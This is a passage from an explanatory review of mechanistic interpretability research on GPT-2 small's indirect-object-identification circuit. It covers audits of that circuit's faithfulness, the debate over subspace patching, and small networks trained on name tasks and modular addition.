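| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies |

Wang and colleagues did not find out why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". They also did not study the MLPs, which they treated as background. Removing any single MLP after the first does little harm, but removing all of them except the first lowers the logit difference to −1.1, which means the model gives "John" a higher probability than the other name. The MLPs must therefore do something that the diagram of heads leaves out.

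### Path patching

The researchers found this chain by working backwards from the answer. At each stage, they used path patching to separate a head's direct effect from its effects through other heads.

Each test measures the effect of one head, the sender, on a chosen receiver, which can be the final scores or the query, key or value of some later heads:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on its three-name counterpart, saving every head's output from both.
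2. Run the original again, giving the sender its output from the three-name sentence and holding every other head at its original output. Record what arrives at the receiver.
3. Run the original once more, insert that recorded value at the receiver only, and let everything after it respond normally. Measure the change in the logit difference.

Because all the other heads stay fixed in the second step, the change can reach the receiver only directly along the residual stream or through MLPs.

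Patching the paths from heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 to the final scores lowered the logit difference a lot, and patching those from 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. To check that the first three heads copy names, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors for various names through each head's $W_{OV}$ matrix and converted the results into token scores. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for these heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

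They then made the name movers' queries the receiver and found the four S-inhibition heads. Patching all four at once shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". They traced the values that the S-inhibition heads copy back to the duplicate token and induction heads, and the induction heads' keys back to the previous token heads.

Several of the early heads are general-purpose and behave the same way on text with no names in it. On random token sequences repeated once, heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the model, and 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three heads that attended most to earlier copies of the current token.

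### Position and token signals

The S-inhibition heads could be passing on a token signal, "avoid the name John", or a position signal, "avoid the place where the first John appeared". In an ordinary sentence both signals have the same effect, so Wang and colleagues built sentences in which their effects differ.

Swapping the names in the opening gives "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The repeated name is still John, but its first occurrence is now where Mary's used to be, which reverses the position signal. Using new names in the same places, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", preserves the position signal and makes the token signal irrelevant. And if Mary becomes the giver, both signals reverse. The researchers took the S-inhibition heads' outputs from such sentences and inserted them into the run on the original. These are the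 resulting logit differences:

| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits all six numbers fairly well:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T ,$$

where $P$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $T$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows from top to bottom. Position thus has more than twice the weight of the name itself. With both signals reversed, the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it used to prefer "Mary", even though the sentence in front of it hasn't changed.

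The position signal is what a programmer would call a pointer, a record of where something is stored instead of a copy of it. It comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. Altering the position signals in those heads' outputs caused at least 88% of the drop that came from altering the S-inhibition heads directly, while changing only the names in those outputs caused less than 8%.

This is an odd use of induction heads, which are named for a simpler job. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, they raise the score for B when A appears again. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 do exactly this on random repeated tokens. In the name task, that would mean predicting "went" after the second "John". But an induction head that attends to "went" also has information about where the first "John" was, and the S-inhibition heads use that information. Someone writing the program by hand probably wouldn't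 add a phrase-repetition predictor as a second detector of repeated names. Training may have led to this use because an induction head was already there, but Wang and colleagues did not study how the arrangement arose or exactly how these heads encode the position.

They guessed that the pointer measures the distance between the two occurrences of "John" rather than counting from the start of the sentence, since adding words to the beginning made no difference. But Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the pointer depends mainly on whether the repeated name came before or after the word "and". They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's output as a sum of a few features that are easier to interpret. Three features in layer 5 mattered for the task, and all three responded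 to repeated tokens that had earlier appeared next to an "and".

They then tested the idea without the autoencoder by replacing the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from other sentences. When those sentences had different names, extra words at the start and extra words between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but still had that name on the same side of "and", the model kept 93% of its logit difference, measured against setting those outputs to zero. When the sentences differed only in having "alongside" instead of "and", it kept just 43%.

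That is evidence against the distance theory, and it also limits how general the procedure is. The rule works for names that the model may never have seen together, but part of it relies on a particular way of joining them, which all 15 templates use. The experiment doesn't show how often GPT-2 small would get a sentence with "alongside" right, since the token signal and other routes might compensate.

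### Heads that take over

The three name movers write the answer, but when Wang and colleagues removed all three, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now raised the score for "Mary". The researchers picked the eight with the largest effects and called them backup name movers.

Four of the eight heads behave much like ordinary name movers, and two attend equally to both names and copy both. One attends more to the first "John", and another seems to follow the subjects of clauses.

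In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by just 0.28, from 2.57 in their setup. Removing the eight backups as well lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of the effects of removing each head alone. Testing the heads one at a time therefore badly underestimates their combined effect.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero at each step. This could make the network less reliant on any one part. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) saw similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model trained without dropout. When they removed one attention layer, a later one contributed more. So models can develop backups without dropout, though it may have encouraged them in GPT-2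 small.

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that the name movers' output makes the backup heads attend less to whichever name the name movers have copied. If that output disappears, the backup heads attend to the name more, without anything in the network having to detect damage. The term "backup" is therefore probably misleading, because it suggests that the heads wait for a failure and then step in.

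Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make the same point in a more general form. They varied the strength of an earlier component's signal gradually, instead of simply removing it, and measured what a later component contributed. The contribution followed a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda ,$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 at the signal's normal strength and 0 when its information about the answer is gone. If $\gamma$ is negative, the later component works against the earlier one all the time. Taking the signal away ends this opposition, and the component's contribution rises from $\text{own}+\gamma$ to $\text{own}$, which looks like a rescue. A component that switched on in an emergency would stay flat until some threshold and then jump.

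Ahmad and colleagues could test ten heads in the name circuit. Seven followed such a line, all with a negative slope, and three did not. Most of the paper's evidence comes from larger models judging statements true or false. Still, for the seven heads, the interaction is also present in the intact model, so "acts only when others are removed" describes what ablation makes visible.

### Heads that push against the right answer

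Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to "Mary" as the name movers do, but they lower its score, so the model would do better on this task without them. When Wang and colleagues ran the circuit by itself, removing both heads raised its logit difference from about 3.1 to 4.07.

The researchers guessed that these negative name movers lower the model's confidence so that its mistakes add less to the loss. Suppose that copying an earlier name is right nine times in ten, and there is only one alternative. A model that gives the copied name a probability of 99% has an average loss of 0.47 nats, almost all of it from the one time in ten that copying is wrong. At 90%, the average loss is 0.33 nats. A head that reduced the model's confidence from 99% to 90% would therefore lower the average loss, even though it would make nine predictions out of ten slightly worse.

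McDougall and colleagues tested this sort of explanation by studying head 10.7 on ordinary web text. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict another "love", since words that have appeared once often appear again. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war". They call this copy suppression. When they removed everything else the head does, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. The head reduces the model's overall loss and overconfidence, so it is useful elsewhere even though it seems to work against the correct answer in the name task.

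Copy suppression also explains some of the compensation when the name movers are removed. Without those heads raising the score for "Mary", the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation to this.

The researchers are less sure why training produces these heads, and offer three possibilities. The heads may reduce overconfidence in general, or they may form to correct cruder copying by earlier layers. The third possibility applies only to models like GPT-2, which use the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end. This gives the model a slight tendency to predict the current token again, which the negative heads could cancel. That can't be the full explanation, because the researchers also found weaker copy suppression in models with separate matrices. To choose between the first two, someone would need to look at copies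 of a model saved while the heads were forming.

### Three tests of the circuit

A plausible explanation of what the 26 heads do could still be wrong about the model as a whole, so Wang and colleagues proposed three tests. All three are based on the average logit difference, written $F$. In their notation, $M$ is the whole model and $C$ is the circuit, run with every head outside it ablated.

**Faithfulness** means that the circuit performs like the model, so that $|F(M)-F(C)|$ is small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56.

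A circuit can score well on faithfulness without being complete. The researchers also tested a simpler circuit with about half as many heads, which left out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. Its gap was only 0.1, smaller than that of the more complete circuit.

**Completeness** is meant to catch missing parts. If a model has two separate mechanisms for the same job, either one can look faithful by itself. But if researchers remove the mechanism they know about from both the circuit and the model, the circuit will fail and the model will carry on. A complete circuit should therefore keep matching the model whatever set of heads $K$ they remove from both:

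$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)| \text{ should be small for every } K\subseteq C .$$

With 26 heads there are about 67 million such sets, so the researchers sampled them. The gaps were small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers. Then the researchers built sets one head at a time, choosing heads that widened the gap, and found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the size of the entire effect they were trying to explain. One of these sets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head, and they could not say what such mixtures had in common. Evidently the model has ways of doing the task that the circuit doesn't include.

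A circuit meets the **minimality** criterion if every head in it is needed, at least in some circumstances. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of others whose removal would reveal its contribution. For example, with three of the four S-inhibition heads removed, the circuit's logit difference was 1.01, and removing the fourth, 8.10, reduced it to 0.24. Every head made a difference of at least 1% of the model's original logit difference, though two of the backup heads, 9.0 and 11.9, were only just above that threshold.

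The chain from the second "John" to "Mary" is well supported, because interventions at each stage change the answer in the expected direction. The claim that these 26 heads are the model's whole method failed the completeness test, and later audits have also raised doubts about how to interpret the 87% figure.

### When both names occur twice

Wang and colleagues used their knowledge of the circuit to predict where the model would make mistakes. If the circuit works by spotting a repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. They inserted a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the one in which John gives something away. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%, and the average logit difference fell to 1.23. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length alone didn't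 cause the errors.

This result helps to separate rules that give the same answers on all the original sentences. "Ignore the name that came last" still gives the right answer with the extra "Mary", because John still comes last. So does "ignore the subject of the final clause", which is closer to how a person would explain the answer. "Remove every name that occurs twice" leaves no name to output, so a model that relied on it entirely might guess and be wrong about 50% of the time. The actual error rate is roughly halfway between no effect and guessing, so repetition matters, but something else still favours Mary.

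In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) looked for what else was involved. The model did better on their version of the sentences, with an average logit difference of 2.12, or odds of about 8 to 1 for the right name. It used all 26 original heads, plus ten extra connections that carry information from the second "Mary" into the heads that detect repetition. Those heads now mark both names as repeats, but the S-inhibition heads don't treat the marks equally. Head 8.6 divides its attention about evenly between the second "Mary" and the second "John", while heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to "John".

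Word order also affected the average logit difference, which was 2.83 when Mary came first in the opening and 1.20 when John did. Nainani and colleagues traced this partly to head 2.2, a previous token head that responds more strongly to whichever name appears first. Who receives the drink doesn't depend on that order, so the effect looks more like a by-product of how the circuit works than a rule of grammar.

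Their study also found a problem with running circuits in isolation. On the sentences with two Marys, the original 26-head circuit scored 2.72 by itself, better than the full model. With a third "Mary", the circuit scored 3.17 and the model only 1.23. This happened because the test ablates every connection outside the circuit, and the original circuit's only route into the duplicate token heads starts at the second "John", so the extra "Mary" never reaches them. By ablating the other routes, the researchers had accidentally given the circuit information about which name to avoid.

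### Repetition and receiving

GPT-2 small chooses between the two names with an algorithm rather than a lookup table. It handles pairs of names drawn at random, and it tracks each name's position separately from the name itself.

The circuit's procedure is more general than finding out who receives something. It works on the two templates that end in "said to", which involve no gift, for the same reason as on the others. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John took a drink from", it would again produce "Mary", even though she is now losing the drink rather than receiving it. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced the circuit in GPT-2 medium, the next model up in size, and similarly interprets part of it as a generic routine for copying one item from a list of options, with other heads ruling some of the options out.

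The experiments would also have had trouble finding anything more. Some part of the model must register that a person's name can follow "gave a drink to", or "Mary" would not get 49% of the probability. But that knowledge raises the scores of both names alike, so it cancels out of the logit difference. Patching from the three-name sentences also leaves that information in place, because they contain the same verbs and objects as the originals. Wang and colleagues set out to explain how the model chooses between Mary and John, so their measurements mostly miss whatever it represents about giving.

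## How much of the model's behaviour the name circuit explains

Since Wang and colleagues published their circuit, other researchers have audited it to test how well it explains the model's behaviour. If GPT-2 small wrongly answers "John" and the circuit answers "Mary", the circuit has failed to explain the model, even though its answer is correct.

### Two accuracy figures for one task

Published figures for how well GPT-2 small does this task differ by about 20 percentage points. Wang and colleagues report 99.3%. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, report 79.7% on 300 prompts and incorrectly describe this as within the range Wang and colleagues found.

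Most of the gap probably comes from the difference in scoring. Wang and colleagues compared only the two names, so the model passed if "Mary" scored higher than "John", even if "the" scored higher than both. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated text by always taking the model's most probable token, and counted a success only if the first word was the right name, so "the" was a failure. The right name's probability averaged only 49% in the original study, so another word will sometimes be the most probable.

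The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object given was "the keys", but on only 19 of the 255 prompts with the seven other objects. "Gave the keys to the" can naturally continue with "car" or "house", so the model may often have written "the" instead of the wrong name. The paper doesn't report what the model wrote. The prompts also came from only four templates, and other random samples gave accuracies of up to 85.7%, so the scoring rule may not account for the whole gap.

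Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi first suspected a cause inside the model. A sparse autoencoder feature labelled "cryptographic keys" was active on 42 of the 61 failures and only 3 of the 239 successes. But when they removed the feature, accuracy on the "keys" prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, so the feature probably just responds to the word.

The audits below compare only the two names, as Wang and colleagues did.

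### What the 87% depends on

The circuit by itself reproduced 87% of the model's logit difference. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the same circuit but changed how they ablated the rest of the model.

Wang and colleagues replaced the entire output of each head outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues instead replaced what travels along each connection outside it, which matches the circuit hypothesis more closely. The score rose, and the median across prompts was well over 100%, so the circuit favoured the right name by a wider margin than the full model did. The score fell when they used resample ablation, which takes replacement values from a single three-name sentence instead of an average over many. It also fell when they ablated heads at every token position, including positions where those heads are part of the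 circuit. Scores were higher when the repeated name came first.

The order of the arithmetic also affected the result. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.5 and 0.5. Averaging the logit differences first, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 2.0 divided by 2.05, or 98%. Calculating each prompt's percentage first gives 87.5% and 500%, which average 294%. On real prompts the percentages vary widely, with a few in the tens of thousands, so the overall figure can be close to 100% even when the circuit and the model differ on many prompts.

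There is often no single correct way to ablate, because the choice of method partly determines what the circuit has to explain. Setting outputs to zero removes even the information that all the test sentences share, so the circuit must explain why the model produces a name at all. Mean ablation keeps that shared information, so the circuit only has to explain why the model produces one name rather than another.

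Miller and colleagues show the same problem in a tiny transformer whose weights came from a known program. One connection carried only token positions, which are the same for every input. That connection counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. So even when the program is known, which connections belong to the circuit depends on the type of ablation. The 87% is a result for one circuit under one test, not the share of the model's behaviour that researchers understand.

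### Agreement on the model's mistakes

These scores come mostly from sentences that the model gets right. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits also make the same mistakes as the model. GPT-2 small gave the wrong name the higher probability in 884 of 100,000 new sentences. The researchers ran four circuits on those 884 sentences and on 10,000 that the model got right.

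One was Wang and colleagues' circuit, and the other three came from programs that look for a small set of connections that preserves the model's output. ACDC removes connections one at a time as long as the output barely changes, EAP-IG ranks them by their effects, which it estimates from slopes, and Edge Pruning trains an adjustable gate on each one. All three programs searched for circuits that matched the model's own probabilities, whether or not its answer was right.

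The table gives the percentage of sentences on which each circuit chose the same name as the model.

| Circuit | Model right, mean ablation | Model wrong, mean ablation | Model right, resample ablation | Model wrong, resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 26 heads | 99.5 | 15.2 | 91.2 | 40.6 |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 97.3 | 11.8 | 91.5 | 24.8 |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 99.1 | 41.7 | 97.8 | 51.4 |
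| Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | 98.3 | 11.4 | 93.7 | 17.6 |

A program that always gave the unrepeated name would match the model's answer whenever the model is right and never when it is wrong. The 26-head circuit comes close to that under mean ablation. Since there are only two names to choose from, the circuit must have given the right name on about 85% of the sentences that the model got wrong, which makes it better at the task than the model it is supposed to explain.

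The circuit matches the model's correct answers far more often than its errors, and narrow margins explain little of this gap. A small disturbance could flip an answer the model chose by a narrow margin, so Zhang and colleagues paired errors with correct answers that had about equally narrow margins. The circuit still matched 94.9% of the correct answers and only 14.8% of the errors.

Errors are also rare, so a search program has few examples to learn from. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in an ACDC search, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

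Circuits don't always match errors this poorly. When a small model filled in documentation for Python code, an EAP-IG circuit matched 69.4% of its errors and 65.6% of its correct answers. For some circuits for multiple-choice science questions, the gap between errors and correct answers shrank or disappeared after matching for margin. On the name task, the gap remained for every circuit and ablation method tested.

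### What the missing heads were doing

Zhang and colleagues next looked for what the 26-head circuit lacked. They searched 3,574 possible additions, each one head's output at one token position, and selected 63. On 26,000 held-out sentences, of which the model got 225 wrong, these additions raised the circuit's agreement with the model's errors from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement with its correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. The larger circuit therefore matched 137 more of the model's errors and 106 fewer of its correct answers.

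Almost any addition might make a circuit err more often, so they also tried random additions with the same structure. These matched between 17% and 41% of the errors, and raising the repeated name's score by a fixed amount matched only 20%, so the particular heads and positions matter.

Some of the heads missing from the circuit carry information about the object. In "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the answer should be "Sara", but the model gives "Courtney" a higher probability. When the missing heads are added to the circuit, the word "bone" changes what the S-inhibition heads read from the second "Courtney". This changes the name movers' query, so they attend more to "Courtney", the name they should avoid.

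Zhang and colleagues tested this route by inserting only the altered S-inhibition signal into the original circuit. The circuit then reproduced 120 of the 137 newly matched errors. In another test, they replaced what heads read from the object with what the same heads would have read if the object had been "snack". This restored the right name in 107 cases. When they repeated the swap but held the S-inhibition outputs at their original values, 68 of those corrections disappeared, so much of the object's influence goes through the S-inhibition heads. They did not find out why a bone has this effect.

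Other missing heads change how the model retrieves the correct name. Five first-layer heads act on that name where it first appears, and the MLPs process the result. This changes the name's key, so the name movers attend to the name less and the negative name movers, which lower its score, attend to it more. Putting these keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Two of the five heads, 0.1 and 0.10, were already in the circuit as duplicate token heads, but only at the second mention of the repeated name.

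This second route may help explain why the blogger ronakrm found that the model's failures cluster around particular names.

Both routes work by disturbing heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified, which supports their account of how the signal reaches the answer. But in GPT-2 small, the object and the particular names also affect the choice, though usually too little to change it. An algorithm that only removed the repeated name would give the same answer whether Courtney was giving someone a bone or a snack. Even the larger circuit misses a quarter of the errors, so it doesn't include everything that affects the choice.

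### Other sentences

The circuit's behaviour on altered prompts also shows that an artificial test can make an explanation look better than it is. On the sentences with extra Marys, the isolated circuit outperformed the model only because ablation had removed the confusion the extra names cause. Nainani and colleagues then restored ten connections for the second "Mary" and ten more for the third. This made the circuit a better explanation of the model, although its logit difference fell to 77% of the model's with two Marys and 78% with three.

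If the rule were to suppress the most repeated name, the model should prefer "John" in sentences that contain "Mary" three times and "John" twice. On average it still prefers "Mary", with odds of about 3 to 1. The same heads therefore work in cases where the simple description gives no answer or the wrong one.

Automatic searches don't yet reliably show how well a circuit found on one form of prompt works on others. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for circuits in GPT-2 on several forms of the name prompt and tested each circuit on the other forms. With one search method and 5% of the model's connections, the circuit from ordinary two-person prompts had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those prompts, where 1 would be a perfect match, and −0.41 on prompts with filler text. A circuit from the filler prompts scored 0.33 on the ordinary ones, higher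 than the circuit found on them. When a circuit fails on the prompts it came from, its failure on others is weak evidence that the model uses a different procedure for them.

### A patch that opens its own route

To find which direction in a vector carries a piece of information, such as the position signal, researchers can patch along a single direction. They change how far the vector extends in that direction to match another run, and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this method can point to a part of the model that isn't responsible for the behaviour.

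Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$. It has three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second plus the third. The output comes entirely from the third value. The first varies with the input, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second could affect the output, but it is always 0.

An input of 1 gives $(1, 0, 1)$ and an input of 5 gives $(5, 0, 5)$. Suppose we patch from the second run into the first along the direction that combines the first two values equally. The sum of those values becomes 5, while their difference and the third value both stay at 1. The result is $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for an input of 5. The patch works because it uses variation in the first value, which the output ignores, to change the second value, which is normally 0. Its success therefore doesn't show that the model uses this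 direction to carry the input.

The same thing can happen in GPT-2 small's layer 8 MLP, which contributes little to the task. It sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, so it can detect the position signal that passes between them. It converts 3,072 internal values into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its internal activity have no effect on anything later, much like the first value in the small network.

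Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer as intended. They applied it inside this MLP and, separately, to the residual stream just after layer 8. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| What they patched | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
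|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later components can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the values at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

(For the residual stream, "later components" means the three name movers.)

Most of the effect of patching the direction in the MLP depends on activity that normally influences nothing, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding one is poor evidence that training created it. The direction in the residual stream passes the same checks. The S-inhibition heads write to it, and it closely resembles the direction the name movers' attention is most sensitive to.

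In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), several of the people who developed DAS reject the word "illusion". They argue that a network's activity naturally varies in directions that later parts ignore, so a direction can represent something real and still have a disconnected part. In the small network, they patch along the third value, which carries the input, and then remove the part of that direction that has no effect on the output. The output falls from 5 to 1.8, so the test seems to reject a direction that does represent the input.

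That figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define a patch using a direction of length 1, and rescaling the remaining part to that length makes the output 5 again. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment. A network with only one output is too simple for this test to distinguish the two, so the argument depends on the evidence from GPT-2 small.

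Wu and colleagues consider that evidence weak because the MLP patch made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time. They conclude that DAS found no relevant structure there. Makelov and colleagues had already argued against this objection. They said that several components often share a signal, so a patch that removes nearly half the preference matters even if it seldom changes the answer. They also admitted that the MLP could contain two real signals that cancel out, though they thought this unlikely.

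The two groups agree about the name circuit itself. Wu and colleagues also found the position signal in the residual stream after layer 8, where patching one direction produced the intended answer about 70% of the time. They add that the signal is more spread out than a diagram of heads suggests. No single layer 8 head was enough to produce the intended answer, and the layer's two S-inhibition heads, 8.6 and 8.10, together produced it less than 20% of the time. The dispute about directions doesn't undermine Wang and colleagues' main experiments, because those patched whole heads.

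### More than one description fits

These audits give no evidence that the name circuit is unique. Circuits with about 260, 402 and 6,498 connections all agree with the model on more than 97% of its correct answers under mean ablation. Requiring a circuit to reproduce the model's errors too would rule out many candidates, but Zhang and colleagues say that passing this test is necessary and doesn't prove that a circuit has the right mechanism.

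Researchers also have some choice in how they name heads. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, checked a "previous token head" from a published name circuit in another small model, Pythia-160M. On 150 passages of general text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. It might behave more consistently on name sentences, but then its label describes what it does in one setting.

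The behaviour can also be described without referring to heads. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) looked for a small set of directions, called a core, that controls the choice between the names. The study covered six models, including three sizes of GPT-2 and versions of LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen. It tested the cores on Wang and colleagues' templates and on new sentences with 40 new names. Intervening on the core reversed the preference in every model. In GPT-2 small, a single direction reversed it only partly. The data showed no natural cutoff for the core's size, so the researchers chose the size by how well the interventions worked.

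The main procedure holds up under these audits, since changing the position signal still changes the model's answer. "Find the names, remove the repeated one, output the other" is a good summary of what the procedure usually does. It leaves out the influence of objects and particular names, the way the computation is spread across many heads, and whatever lets the model choose "Mary" when both names are repeated.

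## Small models trained on purpose: which algorithms appear and when

To learn when gradient descent finds an algorithm, researchers train small networks on one task they choose. They know the rule behind the data, decide which examples the network gets, and can change one thing and train again. GPT-2 small, by contrast, is a single finished model, and nobody can say which sentences in its training text taught it to choose between two names.

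### Six names and two heads

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) reduces the name task to strings such as "Mary John John", with a marker before the names and another after them. After the final marker, the network has to output the name that occurs only once. Six names give 30 ordered pairs for the first two positions, and either name can be repeated in the third, which makes 60 strings. The networks have attention heads but no MLPs, and their residual stream has 8 dimensions, compared with 768 in GPT-2 small.

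With no attention layer, the network can't use the earlier names when it reaches the final marker, so it gives each of the six names a probability of about 17%. With one head, it gives about 50% to each of the two names in the string. With two heads in one layer, it gets every string right. Each of these heads is half the size of the single head, so the network has no more weights than the one-head version.

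A single head has only one $W_{OV}$ matrix, so it copies a name in the same way wherever the name stands. If attending to "John" in the opening raises the score for "John", so does attending to "John" at the end. Two heads can pull in opposite directions. In the trained network, one head attends to both opening names and raises both scores, while the other raises the right name and lowers the repeated one. Some invented numbers show how they combine:

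| | "Mary" | "John" | Each other name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding head | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| Contrasting head | +2.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Total | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The adding head alone would give "Mary" and "John" about 45% each, and the contrasting head alone would give "Mary" 75%. Together they give "Mary" 98%. The roles of the real heads overlap more, since the contrasting head also raises both names somewhat.

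The network could get a perfect score on these strings without detecting repetition, because the repeated name always comes last and ignoring the last name always gives the right answer. Adhikari's results suggest that the network relies partly on this shortcut. When Adhikari gave all the names the same averaged vector, so that only position could guide attention, the contrasting head attended mostly to the last name. With the normal vectors, it also attends to the opening name that isn't repeated, so position doesn't fully explain its attention. A network trained without any position information still got about 70% right. It couldn't identify which name was last, so it must have used some sign that one name occurred twice.

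Every training batch contained all 60 strings, so there were no unseen strings to test the model on. A lookup table would also have scored 100%. The evidence against one is that the heads follow the same pattern across names.

### Why GPT-2's route is longer

Adhikari argues that GPT-2 small uses a longer algorithm, which marks the repeated name before steering attention away from it, because the model had to learn many other tasks at the same time. This is plausible, since some of the heads involved perform the same operation on text without names, and training could have built on heads that already existed. But each of Adhikari's networks learned only one task, so the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

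The strings are also much easier than English. The last name is always in the same place, so a head can find it by position. In ordinary text, names can appear anywhere, and a model has to compare them to find the repeated one. This generally requires an earlier layer, because a head's query at the final word can contain information about other words only if earlier heads have moved it there.

Another of Adhikari's networks is evidence against the many-tasks explanation. It had two layers with one head each and learned only the 60 strings, yet its heads worked in sequence. The first head gathered information at the repeated name, and the second head used it. When Adhikari removed the first head's output from the second head's query, the network lost nearly all its accuracy. A second layer was therefore enough to produce a chain of steps without other tasks. Pressure from other tasks may still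 explain some of GPT-2's extra heads. Training a small network on the same strings together with other tasks, or on names alone but in sentences of varying length and order, could test this.

### Addition on a clock face

Modular addition allows a better test of generalisation, because researchers can hold back most of the sums. It is addition on a clock face, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. Researchers discovered grokking, the late switch from memorising to generalising, by accident on this kind of task. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines 'Grok' Data?*, a member of an OpenAI team went on holiday and forgot to stop a training run, and the network, which had only memorised its sums, began to get new ones right.

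Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes. They used a clock with 113 numbers and trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It learned to place the numbers around circles and add them by rotation. Its score for each possible answer $c$ to the sum $a+b$ is close to

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p},$$

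where $p$ is the number of positions on the clock and $\alpha_k$ is the strength of each term. The frequency $k$ sets the spacing: neighbouring numbers are $k$ steps apart on the circle. When $c$ is the right answer, $a+b-c$ is zero or a multiple of $p$, and every cosine reaches its maximum of 1.

Take 10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock with $k=1$. Each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle instead of the angle itself, and it combines them with a rule from school trigonometry:

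$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y .$$

Here that gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the matching rule for sines gives 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°, or 1 o'clock. The table shows the resulting scores, along with those for a second circle with $k=5$.

| Answer | $k=1$ | $k=5$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 12 or 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 11 or 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
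| 10 or 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 or 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 or 6 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With one circle, the right answer scores only 0.13 higher than the next-best answers. Adding a second circle increases the gap to 1. On a clock with 113 numbers, a single circle would give a gap of about 0.0015. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies, each with its own circle.

The formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss a lot. Keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%, so the part of the scores that the rotation method doesn't explain had been making the predictions slightly worse.

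### When the rotation method forms

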